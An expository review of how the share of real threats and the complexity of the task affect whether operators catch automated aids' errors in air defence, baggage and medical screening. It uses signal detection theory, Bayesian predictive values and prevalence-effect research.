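# How the share of threats and the complexity of the task affect whether operators catch automation errors

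## Threats, automated aids and the errors operators must catch

Operators in air defence, drone control, baggage screening and medical screening often decide with the help of an automated aid, which labels an event a threat or a non-threat, or recommends an action, and leaves the final decision to the operator. These aids make mistakes, and the operator is there partly to catch them, but experiments show that people often fail to do so. How often they fail depends on the operator, the aid and the organisation, and also on the share of events that are real threats and the complexity of the task. Researchers have run many experiments on each of these last two factors alone but relatively few on both together with an aid present, so much of what we can say about their combined effect is inference.

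*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) describes a small simulation, built for the US Army, in which novices identified approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile. Five cues gave some information about each aircraft. The computer used four of them, and the operators had to discover the fifth for themselves. In one version of the task, the computer labelled every aircraft and the operator could reverse any label. The operator therefore had to judge when the fifth cue outweighed the computer's label.

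Real systems work in a similar way. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how two American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, can automatically identify each radar track as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile, using features such as its location, speed and response to an electronic friend-or-foe query. To define the terms, we can use a simpler aid that labels each radar contact hostile or non-hostile. Every contact is an event, and every hostile contact is a threat.

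### Two errors, and what operators do with them

| | The contact is hostile | The contact is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Aid labels it hostile | Correct alert | False alert |
| Aid labels it non-hostile, or stays silent | Wrong all-clear | Correct all-clear |

Many of the experiments use other names for the same four outcomes: hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. The operator catches an error by deciding correctly on a contact when the aid's recommendation is wrong.

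The share of automation errors an operator catches means little unless we also know how often the operator rejects good advice. An operator who overrules the aid every time will catch every error but also reject every correct recommendation. Rejecting correct information can also have deadly results. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one.

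Psychologists sort these failures by what the operator does. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes commission errors, in which people act on an automated instruction or warning without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the aid did not detect it. An operator who fires on an airliner because the aid labelled it hostile makes a commission error, which begins with a false alert. Letting a bomber through because nothing on the screen looked alarming is an omission error, which begins with a wrong all-clear. The distinction is less clear when an aid labels every contact, because an operator who accepts a wrong "non-hostile" label has in a sense followed bad advice, whereas an alarm that fails to sound gives the operator nothing to follow. It is simplest to count both as omissions, since in both the operator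 fails to act on a threat.

Commission errors have killed people. Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues note that a human operator had confirmed the engagement in some of that year's incidents.

Both errors were common in Skitka's own experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The aid failed to prompt them on six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong. Those with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted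 events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The aided students did better across all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84, even though they did worse on the events where the aid was wrong.

Researchers call this pattern automation bias, which means following or relying on an aid's output instead of checking the available evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that it persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra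 effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports automation bias in two laboratory experiments on military identification. People identified enemies and civilian allies, then received random advice from a robot. Their accuracy fell by about 20% because they changed their answers to fit the advice.

Compliance is how the operator responds when the aid raises an alert, and reliance is how the operator responds when it is silent or gives the all-clear, whether or not the aid is right. Both terms refer to observable behaviour rather than a feeling of trust, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* Counts as an advantage because behaviour can be measured directly. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang distinguish blind compliance from compliance after verification. This matters for catching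 errors because only an operator who checks has a chance of finding that an alert is false. Someone who hears a smoke alarm and leaves at once has complied blindly, while someone who looks for smoke, finds it and then leaves has complied after verification.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Two operators, or two aids, can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons. One may be bad at telling hostile contacts from friendly ones, while the other may be good at it but too quick to call a contact hostile. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, measures these two problems separately.

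If we score every contact by how hostile it looks, given its speed, course and so on, the scores of the friendly contacts form a bell curve. The scores of the hostile contacts form a second bell curve, centred on a higher score. The curves overlap because some friendly aircraft fly fast and straight towards the ship and some hostile ones do not. If we then set a cutoff somewhere in the overlap and label every contact above it hostile, friendly contacts above the cutoff become false alerts and hostile contacts below it become wrong all-clears.

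Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two hills. It measures how well a person or an aid tells threats from non-threats. The criterion is the position of the vertical line, that is, how much evidence the person or aid requires before calling something a threat. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the proportion of threats that receive the label "threat", F is the proportion of non-threats that receive it, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose an aid labels 84% of hostile contacts hostile, and 16% of friendly ones. Its d′ is about 2, and its line stands midway between the hills. Move the line half a standard deviation to the right and the aid raises false alerts on only about 7% of friendly contacts, but it now misses about 31% of hostile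 ones. Its d′ is still 2. Moving the criterion trades one error for the other, and only better evidence, or better use of the same evidence, pulls the hills apart.

Operators have their own sensitivity and criterion, and the criterion can shift with the stakes and with experience. McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024), in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, note that identifying military contacts can require operators to combine several cues and adjust their criterion to how often each kind of contact appears. An aid complicates this because operators may demand less evidence to judge a contact hostile when the aid has labelled it hostile than when the aid has cleared it. Blind compliance is the extreme case, in which the operator's criterion for alerted contacts is so low that nothing on the radar screen could change the decision.

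### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Threat share is the fraction of all events that are real threats. One hostile contact for every four friendly ones is a threat share of 20%. Event rate is the number of events that reach the operator per unit of time. The aid's overall error rate is the fraction of its recommendations that are wrong, and the error mix is the split of those errors between false alerts and wrong all-clears. The hypothetical watches below start from the same reference hour and change one quantity at a time.

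| One hour's watch | Contacts | Hostile | Aid's errors | False alerts | Wrong all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 8 | 2 |
| Higher event rate | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 16 | 4 |
| Higher threat share | 100 | 50 (50%) | 10 (10%) | 8 | 2 |
| Higher error rate | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 16 | 4 |
| Different error mix | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 2 | 8 |

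The busier watch has twice as many hostile contacts as the reference watch but the same share of threats. An operator who complains of "more threats" may mean a higher share or only a faster stream of contacts. A higher share changes the probability that a given recommendation is correct (its predictive value). It can also change the errors people make, because they tend to miss more threats when threats are rare and raise more false alarms when threats are common (the prevalence effect). A faster stream does neither by itself, but it leaves less time for each contact.

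The table's row with the higher threat share keeps the split at eight false alerts and two wrong all-clears, which would require altering the aid. In the reference hour, the aid is wrong about 10% of hostile contacts and 10% of friendly ones. If half the contacts were hostile, the same aid would still make ten errors, but five would be false alerts and five would be wrong all-clears. Anyone who raises the threat share without altering the aid therefore usually changes the error mix too, and may attribute the effects of one to the other.

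In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared false alerts with misses while keeping the share of failures, the pace of the trials and the error rate the same. Students steered a drifting target while watching a gauge that left its safe range on half of the 80 trials. Two groups had aids that were wrong on 40% of trials. One aid raised 32 false alerts and missed nothing, while the other missed 32 of the 40 real failures and raised no false alerts. The students went along with 35% of the false alerts but only 5% of the misses. False alerts also slowed responses to genuine alerts, to 1.69 seconds against 0.37 seconds in the group whose aid missed failures. Even while the alarm was silent, the false-alert group steered worse than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge.

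It would be rash to infer from Dixon and colleagues' 5% figure that operators generally catch wrong all-clears. The experimenters had told each group which kind of error to expect, and people who know that an alarm misses four failures in five have little choice but to watch the gauge themselves. In Skitka's study, the aid failed to prompt on only six events in 100, and the students overlooked about 40% of those six. However, the tasks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

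### Three meanings of task complexity

Writers on automation use "complexity" and "difficulty" to mean at least three different things, and each can cause an operator to miss an error for a different reason.

The judgement itself may be hard because the evidence on the screen separates hostile from friendly contacts poorly. The operator's own sensitivity is then low, and even an operator who checks may reach the wrong answer. In the Army simulation, this happened when some of an aircraft's cues suggested a friend and others an enemy.

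Even when the judgement is easy, checking a recommendation can take a lot of time and effort. Schuler and Yang's participants steered a simulated drone and had to report any human figure in a set of four photographs, with an aid that announced "danger" or "safe". People were easy to recognise because nothing else in the photographs resembled them. But the photographs and the steering task were on separate displays, each switch between them took half a second, and each trial lasted only ten seconds, so looking at the photographs lowered the steering score. Over the 100 trials, participants looked less and less. Blind compliance, or accepting "danger" without looking, rose from 29% of alerts in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last. Blind reliance, or accepting "safe" without looking, rose from 44% of "safe" messages to 65%. Steering scores improved and detection scores barely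 changed. It is hard to call this a mistake given how the experimenters awarded points, but participants could not catch the aid's errors when they did not look at the photographs.

Finally, operators may miss errors because they have too much to do. Task load is the number of tasks or events that an operator must handle in a fixed time. It rises with the event rate or when the operator has a second job, such as steering. Under a high load, an operator may never reach the contact that the aid has got wrong, even if the evidence is clear and the check is easy. When Chinnis and colleagues kept the load low, every arrangement that let a person take part beat the computer working alone. When they raised it, being free to reverse any label was no longer enough, and the full benefit remained only where the computer picked out the aircraft with the most conflicting cues and sent the operator to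 those. The experiment was small and its operators were novices, but it combined a shortage of time with hard judgements, and the arrangement that held up directed the operators' limited time to those judgements.

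## How the share of threats changes what a recommendation is worth

Engineers usually describe an aid by how many threats it detects and how many non-threats it wrongly flags. An operator who sees an alert or an all-clear needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This likelihood, called the predictive value, depends on the share of threats as well as on the aid.

### From detection rates to predictive values

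Suppose an aid detects 90% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and 1,000 contacts come in. If 10% of them are hostile, the aid flags 90 of the 100 hostile contacts and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of its 180 alerts are false. If 80% are hostile, the same aid flags 720 of the 800 hostile contacts and 20 of the 200 harmless ones, so about 97% of its alerts are correct.

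Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives these results for any share. Let p be the threat share, H the proportion of threats that the aid flags and F the proportion of non-threats that it flags. Then

P(threat | alert) = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

P(non-threat | all-clear) = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)].

In each formula the top line counts the correct recommendations of that kind, and the bottom line adds the incorrect ones.

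| Threat share | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct | Correct all-clears | Wrong all-clears | All-clears that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

The aid makes 100 errors in every row, and only their kind changes. It would be misleading to say that the aid becomes more trustworthy as threats become common. Its alerts do, but its all-clears get worse, and at an 80% share almost a third of them are wrong. (The total stays at 100 only because this aid errs equally often on threats and non-threats. If it wrongly flagged 5% of non-threats instead of 10%, it would make 55 errors at a 10% share and 90 at an 80% share.)

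Most work on this arithmetic concerns rare threats. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that because collisions are so rare, most warnings will be false even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, works through an imaginary air-cargo scanner that inspects 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner detects 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless items, which looks excellent in testing. But 5% of the 10,000 harmless items is 500 false alarms, so only 90 of the 590 alarms, about 15%, are real.

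How much a recommendation is worth depends on the share of threats among the events that reach a particular aid or operator. In Cazares's example, a second scanner inspects only the 590 items that set off the first. Like the first, it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless items it inspects, but 78% of its alarms are real, mainly because 15% of the items reaching it contain explosives, compared with 1% of those reaching the first. Two operators at the same airport can therefore face very different threat shares. Cazares mentions the opposite problem, that all-clears are less reliable when threats are common, in a footnote, reasoning that fewer defence and homeland-security settings have a high share of threats.

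### How strong the operator's own evidence must be

Operators also have their own evidence, such as a contact's speed and course. We can measure the strength of that evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the contact is hostile divided by its probability if the contact is harmless. A ratio of 4 means that a hostile contact is four times as likely as a harmless one to produce the evidence. The operator's criterion, β, is the likelihood ratio at the cutoff.

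Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the criterion that produces the best average result:

β = (1 − p)/p × U, where U = (benefit of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss).

The numerator of U is what the operator gains by treating a non-threat correctly instead of wrongly, and the denominator is the same gain for a threat. If being right about a threat matters twice as much as being right about a non-threat, U is 1/2. At a 50% threat share, β is then also 1/2, and the operator should call a contact hostile even when the evidence slightly favors a non-threat.

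A recommendation from the aid changes the probability that the contact is a threat, so it changes the ideal criterion. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, replace p with the probability of a threat after each recommendation, which gives

β after an alert = U × (1 − p)/p × F/H

β after an all-clear = U × (1 − p)/p × (1 − F)/(1 − H).

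For the aid in the example, F/H is 1/9 and (1 − F)/(1 − H) is 9. An alert therefore divides the operator's ideal criterion by nine, and an all-clear multiplies it by nine.

When costs are equal, U is 1. At a 10% threat share, the criterion without an aid is 9, so an operator should call a contact hostile only if the evidence is more than nine times as likely to come from a threat as from a non-threat. An alert lowers the criterion to 1, so the operator should overrule it if the evidence favours a non-threat at all. At an 80% share, the criterion starts at 1/4 and an alert lowers it to 1/36, so the operator should overrule the alert only if the evidence is more than 36 times as likely to come from a non-threat as from a threat.

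All-clears, by contrast, become easier to overrule as the share of threats rises. Overruling one takes evidence that is 81 times as likely with a threat as without one when the share is 10%, but only 2.25 times as likely when it is 80%. At every share, the criterion after an all-clear is 81 times the criterion after an alert. Meyer and Kuchar note that this ratio depends only on how good the aid is. The threat share and the costs change both criteria by the same factor.

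### When accepting a false alert is rational

How many of the aid's errors an operator would catch by following these rules perfectly depends on the operator's sensitivity. Suppose that the operator's d′ is 2, somewhat lower than the aid's d′ of about 2.6, that the two costs are equal, and that the operator looks at the evidence for every contact. The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to an experiment on diagnostic aids, then give these figures for the 1,000 contacts.

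| Threat share | Evidence needed to overrule an alert | False alerts caught | Evidence needed to overrule an all-clear | Wrong all-clears caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any for a non-threat | 76 of 90 (84%) | 81 to 1 for a threat | 1 of 10 (12%) |
| 50% | 9 to 1 for a non-threat | 23 of 50 (46%) | 9 to 1 for a threat | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| 80% | 36 to 1 for a non-threat | 4 of 20 (21%) | 2.25 to 1 for a threat | 58 of 80 (72%) |

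The operator in the table reasons perfectly throughout, yet the catch rate for false alerts falls from 84% to 21% as threats become common. A researcher might mistake this fall for complacency. A low catch rate at a high threat share is therefore not enough to show automation bias, and should be compared with what an ideal operator would achieve on the same contacts. The ideal rate is even lower for a less sensitive operator. With a d′ of 1 and an 80% threat share, that operator should reject only about one false alert in a thousand.

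By the same calculation, checking alerts can gain little when threats are common. At an 80% share of threats, an operator who examines all 740 alerts will rightly reject about four and wrongly reject about two, a net gain of two or three correct decisions. At a 10% share, examining 180 alerts yields a net gain of about 61. If each check takes time away from something else, accepting alerts without checking them may be sensible in the first case but would be hard to defend in the second.

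Some evidence suggests that people respond to this difference. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues had participants do a tracking task while answering warnings, with bonuses and penalties for both. Participants answered quickly when most warnings were true and slowly when few were. When the share of true warnings was in between, they mixed fast and slow responses. The experimenters judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs they had set. However, they called the experiment preliminary, and it measured how fast people answered warnings, not whether they rejected false ones.

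So some failures to reject false alerts are rational. How many depends on how bad each kind of error is, and treating the two as equally bad is a poor assumption in air defence. Suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as letting a hostile one through, so that U is 10. At an 80% share, the evidence needed to overrule an alert then falls from 36:1 to 3.6:1. The ideal operator catches 64% of false alerts instead of 21%, but also rejects about 36 of the 720 correct alerts, up from two. If U were above 36, the operator should not fire on an alert unless the other evidence also pointed to a threat.

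In baggage screening, by contrast, missing a bomb is usually far worse than searching a harmless bag, which strengthens the case for going along with the aid. With U at 1/10 and a 10% threat share, the ideal operator needs evidence of 10 to 1 to overrule an alert and catches 44% of false alerts instead of 84%.

Whose payoffs we use also matters. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator and the wider system have the same payoffs. If an organisation punishes missed threats but overlooks needless engagements, an operator may act rationally in their own interest by following false alerts and still do great harm.

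The calculation also assumes that, among contacts of the same kind, the aid's errors are unrelated to the evidence the operator sees. But errors often cluster. Suppose that, at the 80% share, the aid raises 24 alerts in a civilian air corridor, and 12 of the 20 false alerts are among them. Alerts are then correct 97% of the time overall, but only half the time in the corridor. An operator who knows this should overrule alerts there much more readily, and can no longer use the 36-to-1 rule to justify not doing so.

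Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) show in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* how much depends on whether the user can tell good advice from bad. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time. The user is right 60% of the time working alone, but only 40% of the time after rejecting advice, because weighing the advice has used up time. If the user accepts half the advice without being able to tell good from bad, the pair is right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the pair is right 66% of the time, which is still below the 70% that the user would reach by accepting everything.

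The user and the aid get a better result together when the user can judge when to work alone. If the user can predict their own success 70% of the time and loses no time deciding whether to consult the aid, the pair reaches 74%. Air defence operators therefore need to know which cases the aid gets wrong, or which they get wrong themselves, because general caution about the aid is not much use.

Errors that the operator and the aid share have the opposite effect. If a friendly aircraft flies fast and straight at a ship, it may look hostile to both, and the operator's agreement with the alert then adds little. Lehner and colleagues describe the effect of shared errors as small, but their comparison also changes how accurate the user is after rejecting advice. Suppose we hold that accuracy at 60% in their equation, and the user again accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad. The pair is then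 right 74% of the time when the errors are independent, but only 67% of the time when the user never succeeds where the aid has failed. The aid alone is right 70% of the time, so in the second case the user would do better to accept all its advice.

Operators therefore have the most reason to accept false alerts when the share of threats is high, a needless response is not much worse than a missed threat, and they have no independent way to tell which alerts are suspect. Friendly-fire incidents fit at least the second condition poorly.

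### How people fall short of the ideal

An ideal operator keeps two criteria, a low one for contacts the aid has flagged and a high one for contacts it has cleared. Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that real operators do the same, and researchers call this the contingent-criterion or contingent-cutoff model. In experiments, people shift their criterion in the direction of the aid's advice but usually by less than they should, as the sluggish version of the model describes.

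Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall in three experiments with 113 adults. Participants judged whether images of orange and blue dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. In some blocks they had an aid that was right 93% of the time, and they were told this. The aid raised their hit rate from about 82% to 90% and lowered their false alarm rate from about 14% to 9%, but they would have done better still by simply copying it. Their criteria moved by 0.54 standard deviations after one recommendation and 0.60 after the other, when the ideal shift was 1.19 for both. Awarding points for correct answers made little difference.

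It is less clear how people arrive at such results. Bartlett and McCarley found that their data were fitted about equally well by another model, in which people make no finer adjustment and simply defer to the aid some of the times they disagree with it. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the sluggish criterion because the other model fitted best only if participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly between never and always, which seemed implausible. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports that a mixture of the two models, in which people switch between the two strategies at random, best fitted the data from two later experiments.

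Under the sluggish model, operators are more likely to overrule an alert when their evidence against it is strong. Under pure deference, the strength of the evidence makes no difference, so operators may accept even an obvious false alert.

The shortfall also appears in a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants searched X-ray images of bags for a knife with the help of a 93%-reliable aid. They performed about as well as someone who settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. Performance was similar across the three experiments, which varied how common the knives were, among other things.

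If people adjust too little, their performance should fall furthest below the ideal with the most reliable aids. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested this with aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell the categories apart, and the 60% aid did not. Yet participants performed close to the ideal with the 60% aid and far below it with the other two.

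The ideal strategy explains this apparent paradox. If threats and non-threats are equally common and the aid errs equally often on both, overruling the 60% aid should take evidence of only 1.5 to 1, compared with 5.7 to 1 for the 85% aid and 24 to 1 for the 96% aid. People who hardly adjust to the aid will therefore be nearly right with the 60% aid and badly wrong with the 96% aid. Bartlett (2018) explains in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that the best strategy with an almost useless aid is to ignore it. Participants could therefore score as efficient with the 60% aid without using a sophisticated strategy.

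*Leaving money on the table* (2026) extends the result to harder judgements. Its 127 participants fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when their own task was most difficult, the conditions in which they had most to gain from relying on it.

Sluggish operators catch more of the aid's errors than the ideal operator does, but they also wrongly overrule more correct recommendations. In the 1,000-contact example at a 50% share, the ideal operator with a d′ of 2 catches 46 of the aid's 100 errors and wrongly overrules 16 correct recommendations. An operator who moves the criterion only half as far as the ideal catches 67 errors but wrongly overrules about 55 correct recommendations. The sluggish operator makes 87 wrong decisions in total and the ideal operator makes 70, so counting only the errors caught would rank the sluggish operator higher despite the worse overall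 result.

The task probably explains part of the difference between this result and the automation bias in Skitka's flight simulator, where students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had the image in front of them and nothing else to do, while Skitka's students had to look away from a moving target to check the instruments.

The quality of the aid also matters. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed earlier experiments and found that people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. In some of those experiments, people kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. Both mistakes come from failing to match trust to the quality of the aid.

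Operators can make a similar mistake about the threat share. Suppose the ideal operator for a 50% share keeps the same two criteria when the share rises to 80%. This operator catches nine of the 20 false alerts and 37 of the 80 wrong all-clears, while the ideal operator for an 80% share would catch four and 58. An organisation that looked only at false alerts would conclude that the operator had become unusually good at catching errors, even though 21 more hostile contacts got through than with the ideal operator.

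## How operators respond when threats are rare or common

An ideal operator demands more evidence before calling something a threat when threats are rare, and less when they are common. Real people shift in the same direction. This produces the prevalence effect, in which the miss rate is higher when threats are rare and the false-alarm rate is higher when they are common. Most of the evidence for this comes from people working without an automated aid.

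### Misses and false alarms without an aid

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, as Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. False alarms fell as the tools became rarer, according to Wolfe (2016) in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

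Operators can miss fewer threats in total even when their miss rate is higher. In 1,000 images, they would miss 35 of 500 tools at a 50% share and a 7% miss rate, but three of 10 at a 1% share and a 30% miss rate. The prevalence effect concerns the chance that an operator catches each threat that appears, which matters a great deal if the threat is a bomb.

Trueblood and colleagues (2021) asked students to classify photographs of white blood cells as cancerous "blast" cells or harmless ones, varying how common the blast cells were. Epping, Caplin and colleagues describe and reanalyse the data in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). In one experiment, 39 students each judged 21 blocks of 48 images, and blast cells made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each block. In the other, 57 students began with two blocks of 80 images at a 50% share, then did 12 blocks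 at either 10% or 90%. The experimenters announced the share before each block and gave no feedback during the main task. In both experiments, misses fell and false alarms rose as blast cells became more common. Students missed 51.1% of the blast cells at a 10% share, and called more than half of the harmless cells blasts at a 90% share.

Even an ideal observer might do no better than these figures. The formula for the ideal criterion implies that someone with a d′ of 2 who regards both errors as equally bad should miss 16% of threats at a 50% share and 54% at a 10% share. At a 90% share, the same person should raise false alarms on 54% of the non-threats. The shift in criterion becomes a mistake when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer or baggage screening. If being right about a threat matters nine times as much as being right about a non-threat, the ideal criterion at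 a 10% share is 1, the same as when threats and non-threats are equally common and both errors are equally bad.

Combining the judgments of several similar people does not reliably solve the problem. Epping and colleagues took a majority vote of seven students on each blood cell. Voting reduced most error rates, but it raised the miss rate at a 10% share and the false-alarm rate at 90%. In both cases the average student already made that error more than half the time, so the majority usually made it too.

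The best overall estimate of the effect of rare threats comes from Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a target share of 1% to 30% against one of 40% to 60%. People's criteria were about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. Their sensitivity hardly changed, and the small difference could easily be chance. Comparisons with a larger gap between the two shares showed larger shifts in criterion.

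The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most of the low shares were between 2% and 5%. The analysis did not cover shares above 60%, which means that far fewer experiments support the claim that common threats produce more false alarms. Sensitivity also sometimes changes with the share, as it did in studies of cytologists and baggage screeners that Chen and Howe (2016) cite in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

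### People respond to the share they believe in

People can adjust to the share of threats only if they know it or can work it out. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) gave 25 novices the blood-cell task without telling them how common blast cells were. Each novice judged 360 images with feedback after every answer and 360 without. Blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 images in each set and 20% of the rest. The novices' criteria became stricter once blast cells were rare if they received feedback, but did not reliably change if they didn't.

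Trueblood's students received no feedback either, but the experimenters had told them the share. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature, with larger shifts in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none. They suggest that when targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that "no target" was the right answer, which makes people even more likely to give it.

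The shift can reverse when people have no feedback or prior knowledge and the category is vague. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous, purplish dots blue. A reversal seems less likely with guns or aircraft, which are more clearly defined, but the experiment shows that rarity doesn't always shift judgement in the same direction.

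Operators seldom learn straight away whether they were right. A screener who clears a bag containing a knife may never hear about it. Operators usually have a rough idea of the threat share from training and experience, and they can hold on to it after the share changes. Some of Lyu's novices had the feedback session first and so had learned that blast cells were rare. When they started the session without feedback, half the cells were blasts again, but they kept their strict criterion throughout the 120 images. An air-defence crew that moves from a quiet sector to a busy one could make the same mistake and miss more hostile contacts than it should.

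### A stricter criterion and an earlier end to the search

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that rare threats change two thresholds: the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a threat, and the quitting threshold, which determines how long a person keeps looking before deciding that there is no threat. A screener can therefore miss a gun either because the criterion is too strict and the screener takes the gun for something harmless, or because the screener quits before looking at it.

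The blood-cell task requires almost no searching, because each photograph shows one white cell near the centre. Misses still rose when blast cells were rare, so quitting the search early cannot fully explain the increase.

Eye tracking can separate the effects of the two thresholds when people search a crowded image. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, review eye-tracking experiments in which people searched for rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects before answering and took longer to reach the target, which is evidence of a poorer search. But they were also slower to recognise rare targets that they had looked at directly, and more likely to miss them. A short search cannot explain this, so both thresholds seem to matter.

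In one study, people also searched for longer when targets were more common. Chen and Howe had 14 volunteers look for a faint letter T in noisy images. When 4% of the images contained a T, the volunteers took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide that there was none. Thirteen of them also did a version in which the experimenters raised the share to 44% by adding many images that all contained a T. In that version, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that there was no T, and they were probably also more willing to report one. The time they took to report a T they had found did not reliably change. However, the added images came with feedback, so the share was not the only difference between the versions.

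Extra search time does little to help a screener who looks at the threat and still calls it harmless. Chen and Howe describe earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which longer compulsory search times did not reduce misses in a difficult search. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, describe studies of chest X-rays in which readers who expected more disease looked for longer but were no more accurate.

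Which of the two thresholds matters more may also depend on the display. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the low prevalence effect in dynamic search, where the display changes as people watch, to the threshold for responding to an item. If this is right, findings about early quitting in still images may not apply to radar.

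Some misses are just keypress errors. People who have answered "no" a hundred times in a row may press the same key again before they can stop themselves. According to Chen and Howe, letting people correct their answers removes the effect in simple searches but not in difficult ones. Kunar's mammogram experiments allowed corrections, so such errors probably explain little of their results.

A change of criterion can happen in different ways. Trueblood and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. According to Lyu and colleagues, novices mainly shifted their starting point, so they leaned towards the more common answer before they had seen the cell. Experts mainly changed how they evaluated the cell itself.

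This split between novices and experts may not be clean. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* (2018), a cue that the next image was more likely to be a blast cell slightly shifted the starting point of both novices and pathologists. An alert that arrives before the operator has looked at the evidence resembles this cue and may bias the decision in the same way.

### Trained professionals

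Training does not seem to remove the effect. Wolfe describes a study of breast-cancer screening in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also mixed the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months. Only about three or four in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the extra cases barely changed that share. In the normal workload, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate when half the cases were positive, and they raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

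Wolfe suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of all misses in screening. This figure is rough because the cancers were fairly subtle and reading test cases differs from daily work in more than the share of cancers. But Wolfe reports similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and cytologists reading cervical-cancer tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

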